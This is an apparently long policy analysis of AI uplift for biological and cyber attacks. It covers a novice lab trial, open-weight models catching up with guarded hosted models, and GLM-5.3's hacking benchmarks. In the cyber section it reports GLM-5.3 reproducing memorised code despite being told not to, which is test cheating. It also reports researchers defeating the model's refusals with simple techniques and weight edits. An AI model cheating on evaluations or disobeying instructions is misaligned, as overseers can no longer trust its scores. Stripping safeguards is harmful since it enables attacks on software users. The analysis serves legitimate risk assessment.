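With a model that is right 90% of the time, the chance is about 35%. Real projects are more forgiving, because a failed experiment shows that something was wrong and the user can ask again. Still, the calculation shows how a model could be nearly useless to a novice at one level of accuracy and very useful at another that looks only slightly higher on a test.

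Other explanations concern the people more than the models. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. But those who used models more did no better at growing cells, so underuse does not fully explain the result. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

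How much newer models will help an attacker depends on which explanation matters most. Wrong advice should become rarer as models improve, and an attacker can learn to ask better questions. Manual skill will improve more slowly, though better explanations and feedback on photographs might help. The findings about wrong advice therefore make the trial's headline result less reassuring about later models. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

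The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks and nobody could show them how to do anything.

### People who already have training

A trained biologist can spot many of a model's wrong answers, ask a more precise question and carry out the experiment. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why models seem to speed up professional research but did so little for the novices in their study.

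But a trained biologist also needs less help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a project from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and a trained team's from 20 in 100 to 30 in 100. The novice's chance doubles and the team's rises by only half, but the model adds 100 times as much risk per attempt when the team uses it, because the team started with a much higher chance of success. A company that measures uplift only as a ratio, and only in novices, would miss this larger increase in risk.

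Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that a model's safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't slow down a sophisticated state. A state weapons programme has its own experts and can do without both hosted and open-weight models. A capable open-weight model could probably make the largest difference to a small group with some scientific training and no state support. There are far fewer such groups than novices, but a larger share of them could succeed in making a weapon.

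There is much less evidence about trained users than about novices. The scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure wanted Claude's help with sensitive biology, but nobody measured how much they gained from it. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents can take the first steps in using specialist biology software, which could reduce the expertise needed to use it. They recommend testing whether agents can also do design work.

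Companies have begun to test for help at this level. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three such tests that OpenAI reported in November 2026. In one, the model predicted which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another measured whether it could invent new methods in computational biology. In the third, an outside company measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could complete on its own. These abilities would be useful to a professional but to few of the trial's novices.

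### When open models passed the guarded level

Anthropic first applied its stronger biological safeguards in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It said it could not rule out that the model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain biological weapons and use them (threshold quoted in Greenblatt 2025, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*). OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it began treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology.

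Open-weight models reached the general level of these systems within about eight months. By January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had nearly matched GPT-5, a newer model than the two that had triggered safeguards. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 went well past that level in June.

A model's general ability is only a rough guide to its ability in biology, and independent biology tests of open-weight models are scarce. The most useful one is by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, which tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, says SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both are much newer than the models that triggered safeguards in 2025. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, all of which had both legitimate and harmful uses.

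CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on biology, but only to see how readily it would answer sensitive questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not score accuracy, so a detailed answer full of mistakes would have counted as compliance. The closest thing to a measure of knowledge in CAISI's report is GPQA Diamond, on which GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. These scores are only weak evidence about dangerous skills, because GPQA covers chemistry and physics as well as biology and was not designed to measure such skills.

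RAND reached a similar view from its own tests of several open-weight models. Guerra calls their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and says removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap. The safeguards were not strong to begin with. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the most cautious hosted model refused almost all of the dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half.

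| Date | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic can't rule out that Claude Opus 4 significantly helps people with basic training | |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT Agent as High in biology | |
| August 2025 | | gpt-oss, trained for harm, is about level with o3 in biology but below High |
| January 2026 | | Kimi K2.5 nearly matches GPT-5 in general ability |
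| June 2026 | | GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 in general ability and trails the newest hosted models by a few months in biology |

So since about the beginning of 2026, open models without biological safeguards have been as capable as the models for which companies first thought those safeguards necessary. Whether these open models can provide the dangerous help the companies feared depends on whether the companies judged the risk correctly.

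The trial is unusually relevant because its participants used Claude Opus 4 with the filters off. They also resembled the people in Anthropic's definition, since half came from biological sciences and a third from other sciences or engineering. If Opus 4 had greatly increased what such people could do in a laboratory, the trial would probably have shown it. The early triggers therefore look precautionary, as the companies presented them. The trial could still have missed a moderate effect, and Anthropic's definition covers planning and obtaining materials as well as laboratory work.

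This doesn't settle the question for the open-weight models of late 2026, which are considerably stronger than those the participants used. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published. Guerra told Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but this was a judgment made in August 2026 about a fast-moving field, not a trial result.

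Open-weight developers have done little to evaluate the particular risks of releasing weights. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from January 2025 to April 2026. They looked for four kinds of evaluation suited to those risks. One family had all four, and most had none.

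Anthropic has since replaced its single threshold with two levels for chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 it treated the lower level, CB-1, as reached, but judged that its models had not reached the higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. A company may treat a level as reached out of caution, so this doesn't prove that a hosted model has given anyone the means to build a weapon. But if CB-1 marks a real danger, the lag implies that open-weight models already pose it or will within months.

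Open models would also trail hosted ones in reaching CB-2. If a hosted model reached it on 1 March 2027 and the lag was four to ten months, open models would reach it between July 2027 and January 2028. The true lag in biology could fall outside that range, because none of the estimates covers biology. Developers could lengthen the lag by filtering their training data. The trial of novices would offer little reassurance about CB-2 even if its models were up to date, because people trying to make a novel weapon would most likely have training.

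### Materials and skill as the bottleneck

Sceptics argue that none of this matters much because information was never the main obstacle. Guerra, who takes the risk seriously, describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. The experts whose transcripts alarmed the New York Times also accept that an attack would take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions.

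The record so far supports the sceptics. Successful biological attacks are extremely rare, and David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. Those who do rarely also have deep biological expertise and resources. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials or making a dangerous biological agent on its own.

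The trial's low success rates support the sceptics more directly. About 94% of participants failed, even though the organisers provided the materials and equipment. An attacker would also have to obtain these without attracting attention.

The best reply is that a bottleneck elsewhere limits the risk without cancelling the uplift. If an attack requires materials, laboratory work and release, and these are independent, its chance of success is

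P = P(materials) × P(laboratory work) × P(release)

A model that doubles the second factor doubles the product, however small the other two factors are. If the chance of obtaining materials is 1 in 1,000, the product is still tiny after doubling, and the sceptics are right that controls on materials are the main reason the risk is low. But that protection lasts only as long as the controls hold, and an open-weight model will still be available if they weaken.

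The number of people who try also matters. In an essay that Transformer quotes, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that a model could give them the skill they lack to act on their motives. Guerra also suggests that a model might motivate someone to cause harm, which no laboratory trial would detect.

If 100 people a year attempted an attack and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, there would be about one successful attack every thousand years. If models multiplied each person's chance by 1.4, the trial's central estimate, there would be one about every 700 years. If they multiplied it by 2.6, the top of the trial's range, and twice as many people tried, there would be one about every 190 years. The starting numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones to within a factor of ten. The trial was too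 small to distinguish 1.4 from 2.6, but the difference is worth a great deal of effort to measure, because an attack could kill millions and new defences take years to build.

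## The test case in cyber security: Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Cyber security allows a more direct test of the argument than biology does, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. It also has a nearly complete case to study. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. By about the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which did almost as well as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own tests of how well models build attacks. By then the best American models were well ahead of both.

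### From April to August

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026). It launched Project Glasswing to give the model to trusted defenders, rather than selling it, so that they could look for flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner doesn't want, such as hand over files. Anthropic expected other models to gain the ability to build such exploits and wanted defenders to have it first.

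Later in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a hosted model that came close to Mythos Preview and was the second to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. So although Anthropic kept Mythos Preview private, the public's protection soon depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well.

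In June the American government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, and Anthropic suspended it worldwide. According to CAISI, Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* describes the suspension as an opening for Chinese developers, because it made customers doubt whether they could rely on American models. Fable later became generally available again, while Mythos 5, the same model without its cyber safeguards, stayed restricted to vetted organisations.

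Two more Chinese models followed in the summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to vetted defenders | 0 |
| 16 June | Zhipu releases GLM-5.2's weights | 70 |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 and plans to publish its weights by 27 July | 100 |
| 14 August | Zhipu announces GLM-5.3 and offers it as a hosted model | 129 |
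| About 28 August | Zhipu releases GLM-5.3's weights | About 143 |

The last date is approximate. Zhipu promised to release the weights in about two weeks, and IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that it met that schedule.

Zhipu also treated its model as dangerous, but only briefly. It said that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had grown faster than expected during post-training. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the company planned to finish its security assessments, strengthen the safeguards and reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users before releasing the weights. It had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But Axios reports that Zhipu admitted it could not control how people modified or used the model after releasing it.

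Zhipu argued for releasing GLM-5.3 anyway, saying that a few closed providers should not control advanced tools for cyber defence, and that small security teams and open-source developers needed them too. This is a fair criticism of Glasswing, since a programme for vetted organisations tends to miss the volunteers who maintain much of the most widely used software. Zhipu also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, which it could have done without publishing any weights.

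Reports disagree about GLM-5.3's licence, probably because there are two models. IlSoftware.it says the licence for the full model, which has about 744 billion parameters, requires some companies that host it and earn above a certain revenue to undergo a security review by Zhipu. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, for a model with 320 billion parameters. That is close to the size of GLM-5.3-Flash, which has the MIT licence, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*. A security review might make large hosting companies more careful, but it would not affect a criminal with a private copy.

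### Finding a flaw, exploiting it and running an attack

Finding a flaw, building an exploit and carrying out a whole attack are different abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. News reports often describe all of these models as good at hacking, without distinguishing between these abilities.

To find a flaw, a model reads a program's code or feeds the program unusual input until something goes wrong. Most of what turns up is useless to an attacker. noze points out that in research for CyberGym, a popular test of hacking ability, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed new flaws after people checked them by hand. The test itself gives a model the code and a description of a known flaw, and the model has to write an input that triggers it, so CyberGym's score does not measure how well a model finds new flaws.

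Building an exploit is usually harder than causing a crash, because the attacker has to control the program rather than just stop it. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It scores models by how far they get, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes, so a model can get a respectable score without building a complete exploit.

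A whole attack may not need an exploit of this kind. An intruder might get in with a stolen password, then move from one machine to the next through badly configured systems. This takes planning, patience and keeping track of what has already failed. AISI's 32-step company network tests these skills.

Kimi K3 was much better at attacking a network than at building complete exploits. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model reached the last stage for none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading models reached it for 20 on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

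The network was easier to attack than a real one in important ways. It had no defenders, models weren't penalised for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path to the end. But many real organisations have small, weakly defended systems, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack such systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

### How GLM-5.3 scored

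Zhipu's own results first drew attention to GLM-5.3, and nobody had verified them when Reuters reported them in August. The figures here are from Zhipu's model card, the page describing the model for people who download it. ExploitGym is a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, and the table gives the number completed.

| Model | CyberGym (%) | ExploitBench (%) | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
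|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2 | 24.4 | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 105 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1 | 40.0 | 80 | 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6 | 76.5 | 216 | 293 |

Reuters gives the Fable 5 figures as those of Mythos 5.

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, but the test no longer distinguishes well between these models, since only about 7 points separate the best from the worst. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than seven times as many tasks as GLM-5.2 in six hours. The two exploit tests show that Zhipu greatly improved its model in two months but that it was still far behind the leaders.

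ExploitGym's time limits favor faster models. Zhipu calculated the time from each model's typical speed, so Kimi K3 could write only about a third as much as GLM-5.3 in the same two hours. With six hours, Kimi K3 nearly doubled the number of tasks it completed, while GLM-5.3 completed about a quarter more. This difference in speed would matter little to an attacker who had a week.

The ExploitBench scores that Zhipu reported for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly match the 24% and 32% that UK AISI and CAISI measured independently. Zhipu therefore probably ran the test properly, although this doesn't confirm the score it reported for its new model.

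Anthropic ran ExploitBench too and counted complete exploits. GLM-5.3 built one in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%), according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

In Anthropic's second benchmark, which it wrote itself, the models had to take control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed them all. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3. There were too few successes to show that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are equally good, and Mythos Preview could be twice as good or no better.

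The company also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session, the model found several in a browser and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer. The researchers found others in drivers and in software for network devices. These findings are more worrying than a benchmark score because the flaws were real and new. But skilled people took part, so the sessions do not show what the model would find alone or with a beginner.

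Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model. GLM-5.3 moved between machines and repaired its own tools when they failed. Irregular had seen the same progression in hosted models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By that comparison, GLM-5.3 may have been as much as eight months behind hosted models in whole attacks, while it was four or five months behind Mythos Preview in building exploits.

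The cheating in Pogorelec's title happened in separate tests, in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which the instructions did not forbid. When Irregular did forbid reproducing code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the right answer.

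A model that has memorised the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the altered version with it. This doesn't work for a real flaw that nobody has found, because that flaw is already in the original. Scores on planted flaws can therefore overstate a model's ability to discover new ones. Irregular has seen hosted models use memorised code too, so this may not change the models' ranking much. It is also no reason to discount the three completed attacks, which required the model to get through a network.

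### How well its safeguards held

GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. It refused some of Anthropic's requests, but Anthropic got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the refusals by altering the weights, and the model could still do most of its normal work. Zhipu's two weeks of preparation therefore did little to protect the downloadable version.

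Fasano and colleagues say the same simple techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The comparison is useful to someone deciding how to offer a model, but it does not show that Zhipu was unusually careless. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not prevent UK AISI and CAISI from using it to attempt exploits and attacks.

Hardware was a bigger obstacle than the safeguards. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up roughly 750 gigabytes, and Ahmed notes that running it requires heavy hardware. It was larger and less capable than the model described in a Lawfare article, which says that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Hugging Face still counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, though one user can download it many times, and listed 37 compressed versions that need less memory.

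### Whether a model equal to Mythos Preview has arrived

Anthropic warned in April that models with Mythos Preview's abilities would spread, and on 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that "those models have now arrived". In an assessment published twelve days earlier, CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model but well below current American models, about four months behind.

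These findings are compatible, although they sound contradictory. Mid-April was four months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic compares GLM-5.3 with its own model from April, while CAISI compares it with the models that had come out since.

Those newer models were much stronger. In the tests that UK AISI and CAISI published in July, the leading models built complete exploits for about half of ExploitBench's flaws. In Anthropic's tests, both GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview succeeded in fewer than 15% of attempts. The exact ratio deserves little weight because the testers may have used different set-ups, but GLM-5.3 was also far behind the leaders in Zhipu's own scores.

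Anthropic's comparison is more relevant to the argument about delay, which concerns a fixed level of ability. In April, Anthropic judged a certain level too dangerous to release, and less than five months later a model close to that level was available to everyone.

Anthropic's results still don't fully support the word "equivalent". Its two benchmarks measure exploits, but Mythos Preview could also complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's scenarios, which suggests that it has some of that ability, but Irregular used a different test.

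Anthropic also had something to gain from its findings. It sells models that compete with Zhipu's, has accused Zhipu of copying Claude, and would benefit if governments or customers became wary of open-weight models. Ahmed also points to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 within three days by warning about open-weight models that are strong at hacking. However, Anthropic's report does not promote the company's own models well, since it says that a cheaper rival had nearly caught up with a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell.

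Other testers have confirmed some of Anthropic's claims. CAISI and Irregular both rank GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in hacking, and Irregular's results support the claim that the model's safeguards are weak. The evidence that GLM-5.3 closely matches Mythos Preview comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests. Zhipu's ExploitBench score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 adds some support, because CAISI had measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview. But both companies have an interest in GLM-5.3 scoring well, Zhipu to make it look capable and Anthropic to make it look dangerous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two neutral testers would be.

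Some people doubt that Mythos Preview's capabilities matter as much as Anthropic says. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without such models. It also reports a claim by the security firm Aisle that its own system beats Mythos in several tests, though Aisle has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the system. The broader doubt is reasonable when it comes to finding flaws, but it applies less to attackers who lack the skill to exploit them.

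In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues nearly the opposite. He says no single task is the bottleneck in most cybercrime, so a model that helps with many tasks, on a private machine where nobody can monitor it, could do more for criminals than a stronger model they can't get. He imagines hackers managing teams of agents and checking on them occasionally. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported similar worries among security researchers, who thought GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to access.

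Saxe's argument is a forecast, but Kimi K3's results make it more plausible, because the model completed a whole network attack even though it could not build a complete exploit for Chrome. If Saxe is right, criminals did not have to wait for GLM-5.3. The dangerous period for poorly defended networks may have begun with weaker open-weight models, while Mythos Preview's level of capability matters more for attacks on well-protected software such as browsers.

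### What defenders did with the head start

Defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If they found all of these in the 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, they averaged about 70 a day, which is probably a difficult pace for the people who have to fix the software.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until developers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. The number of flaws found through Glasswing that developers had fixed by the end of August would be a better measure of what the head start achieved than the total number found, and it was almost certainly lower.

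Zhipu's own search gives an idea of how long this can take. The company says its models and security teams in China found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 of them were medium to high severity and that some were about 40 years old. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed only 53, or about 2%, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. It was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects.

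Researchers usually wait for a fix before they disclose a flaw, so most of the remaining 2,383 flaws could probably still be exploited. Outsiders could not check them because they had not been disclosed. Some of the flaws Zhipu reported were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run, and in widely used VMware and Apache software. If these findings are genuine, an open-weight developer's models could find flaws in important software that remained after four months of work by Glasswing's defenders.

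Publishing a fix can also help attackers for a time, because it reveals where the flaw was and anyone who hasn't installed the fix is still exposed. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months.

Anthropic tested how cheaply an open-weight model could carry out this kind of work. It gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of a person's attention. It cost $20.40 at Zhipu's prices. An organisation that takes a month to install updates would be exposed for most of that month, even if a defender with Mythos Preview had found the flaw first.

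Open-weight models also helped defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its servers, in which OpenAI's models took part, after hosted models refused to help. Glasswing gave its members a stronger model sooner, but Hugging Face could start work with GLM-5.2 without persuading anyone that it was a defender.

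### Attacks with open models

Researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios reported this on the day Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, about two weeks before the weights came out, so the attack can't have resulted from that release. "Open-source agent" may also refer only to the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in which case the model itself could be hosted or open-weight. The attack is good evidence that attackers are automating their work, but it doesn't show how much an open-weight model contributed.

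It will often be hard to tell whether an attacker used GLM-5.3, because Zhipu can't monitor private copies of its models and victims can't see which model helped plan an attack. Investigators might recover an attacker's tools or find a machine that the attacker forgot to wipe, but they can't count on it. Documented cases will therefore understate how important open-weight models are to attackers, and finding few such cases in the months after GLM-5.3's release would be only weak evidence that criminals were not using it.

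## What a delay of a few months is worth

Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability is worth something if people use the time to make it less harmful before everyone has it. This is true even if every such capability spreads as quickly as Mythos Preview's did and restrictions on hosted models only postpone the spread. The value of the delay depends largely on how long the defences take to put in place.

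### The case for adapting

Toner lays out the usual case for strict control and accepts all of it except the conclusion. AI is improving quickly at programming and research, the argument goes, and at some point it could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new biological weapons. Enough people would try, and society can't reliably stop them at present. Supporters of strict control conclude that the only way to manage the danger is to keep such models from spreading at all, which they call nonproliferation.

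She objects that the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, and any fixed level keeps getting cheaper to reach. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, an estimated 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control every model at that level would have had to watch one company at first and dozens within a few years.

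Nuclear weapons depend on scarce uranium, but permanent control of them still required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Toner expects a similar regime for AI to become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner would instead put the effort into using the preparation window and lengthening it, by releasing open equivalents later and forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want something close to this and would be content to delay open releases by a year or two while defenders prepare. The dispute is therefore partly about wording, although two years is several times longer than the lag that testers measure.

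Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible preparations by where they interrupt an attack. For example, international agreements on tracking and prosecuting terrorist groups might deter a group from using a model to attack a power grid. Fixing the grid's software might keep the group out. If it gets in anyway, engineers who have practised restarting the grid can limit the damage. These measures work equally well whether the attackers used an open-weight model, a stolen one or a jailbroken hosted one, so they also protect against failures of the restrictions.

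AISI's narrower version of the argument concerns only cyber defenders with access to the best hosted models. Toner lists many preparations that need no AI, such as teaching critical infrastructure operators what to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

### A simple model of exposure

Suppose a hosted model gains a dangerous capability at time 0, an open-weight model gains it L months later, and defenders need D months to prepare. Suppose also that the expected harm is the same every month while attackers have the capability and defenders aren't ready, and that the harm stops once the defence is ready.

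If the hosted model had no restrictions, people would be exposed for D months. If it has restrictions that hold, the exposure is

D − L months, or zero if L is larger than D

With a five-month lag, this gives the following results. The numbers are illustrative, though five months is within the range AISI measured in cyber security.

| Months the defence takes | Months exposed without restrictions | Months exposed with a five-month lag | Share of exposure removed |
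|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 63% |
| 36 | 36 | 31 | 14% |

A five-month lag removes five months of exposure whether the defence takes eight months or three years, so the last column understates the value of a delay in the three-year case. If a month of exposure to biological attack causes ten times as much expected harm as a month of exposure to hacking, a five-month delay is worth ten times as much in biology, even though it removes a much smaller share of the exposure. But it still leaves 31 months of exposure, so it doesn't solve the problem.

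Greenblatt guesses that about 100,000 more people would die each year in expectation if developers openly released models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. At that rate, a five-month delay would save about 42,000 lives. This is one person's guess. In the trial, novices with models did no better in the laboratory than novices without them, which is a reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 were that dangerous. Greenblatt also thinks open-weight models help safety research and make the public more aware of AI, which could reduce the larger risks from much more powerful systems.

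The formula also implies that finishing a defence one month sooner is worth the same as one more month of lag. Once the lag is longer than the time needed to finish the defence, further delay only keeps the capability from people who would have used it well.

These results assume that the restrictions hold from the first day and that defenders start at once, have access to the capability, and don't slow down because the public can't get the model. If defenders start three months late, the eight-month defence leaves six months of exposure instead of three. If they do nothing until the weights come out, they are exposed for the full eight months, and the delay only postpones the danger.

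The assumption of constant harm probably makes the delay look less useful than it is. Defences usually arrive bit by bit, so the earliest months are the most dangerous, and those are the months that a delay removes. If the monthly harm falls steadily to zero over the D months, the share of harm removed is

1 − (1 − L/D)²

which is 86% for the eight-month defence and 26% for the 36-month one. Attackers who need time to learn how to use a new model would push the figures back down.

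### How quickly organisations fix their software

In cyber security, defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix and get people to install it. There is good data on the last step. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual study of thousands of data breaches, which covers the year to October 2025. The telecoms company looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the American cyber security agency, CISA, lists because attackers already use them. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days, up from 32 the year before.

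The median fix takes 43 days, well under a five-month lag of about 150 days, but half take longer and many organisations never finish. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. According to Blizine (2026), a site that reposted an account of the same data, they partly fixed another 58% and did nothing about 16%. These flaws should have been a high priority, since criminals were already using them. If nobody ever patches a machine, D is infinite and a delay only postpones the danger.

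One reason for the decline is that organisations have more to fix. The median organisation had 16 of the listed flaws in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. His employer, Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of such repairs, but it also sells security software and benefits when customers worry about falling behind.

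Stronger models find flaws faster, but that can add to the backlog of patches waiting to be installed. A columnist in TechFinitive's *When it comes to keeping up with AI-powered updates* writes that Google and Adobe have moved to weekly or bi-weekly patches since Mythos appeared, and that Microsoft now issues about a thousand a month. He thinks most organisations can install the important Windows updates automatically, but that no IT team can keep up with all the rest. This is one person's account, but it fits Verizon's figures from before Mythos. Finding 50 more flaws won't do much to protect an organisation that couldn't deal with 16 urgent ones.

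Attackers have become much faster. Google measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack on the flaw it fixes. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates it at minus seven days for 2025, meaning that on average the first attack came a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull this average down a long way, but even instant patching comes too late for those flaws.

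A lag of several months between models can still help defenders, despite these figures. IT Brew's *By the numbers* quotes Verizon's claim that AI is shrinking the time for defence "from months to mere hours", but Verizon means the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack on it, not the lag between models. Five months of preparation lets defenders find and fix old flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them, so attackers can't later use those flaws in a surprise attack.

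A single delay can't help with flaws that programmers introduce after the open-weight model is out, and they introduce new ones all the time. From then on, defenders have to keep finding and fixing new flaws faster than attackers can use them. A delay therefore gives the most protection to software such as browsers, whose makers can clear their backlog of flaws in a few months and whose users install updates automatically. It gives less protection to something like an old hospital scanner that nobody dares to update.

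Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an attack on a software flaw, in data that predate the latest frontier models. It was the first time in the report's 19 years that more breaches began this way than with stolen credentials.

### How quickly biological defences can be ready

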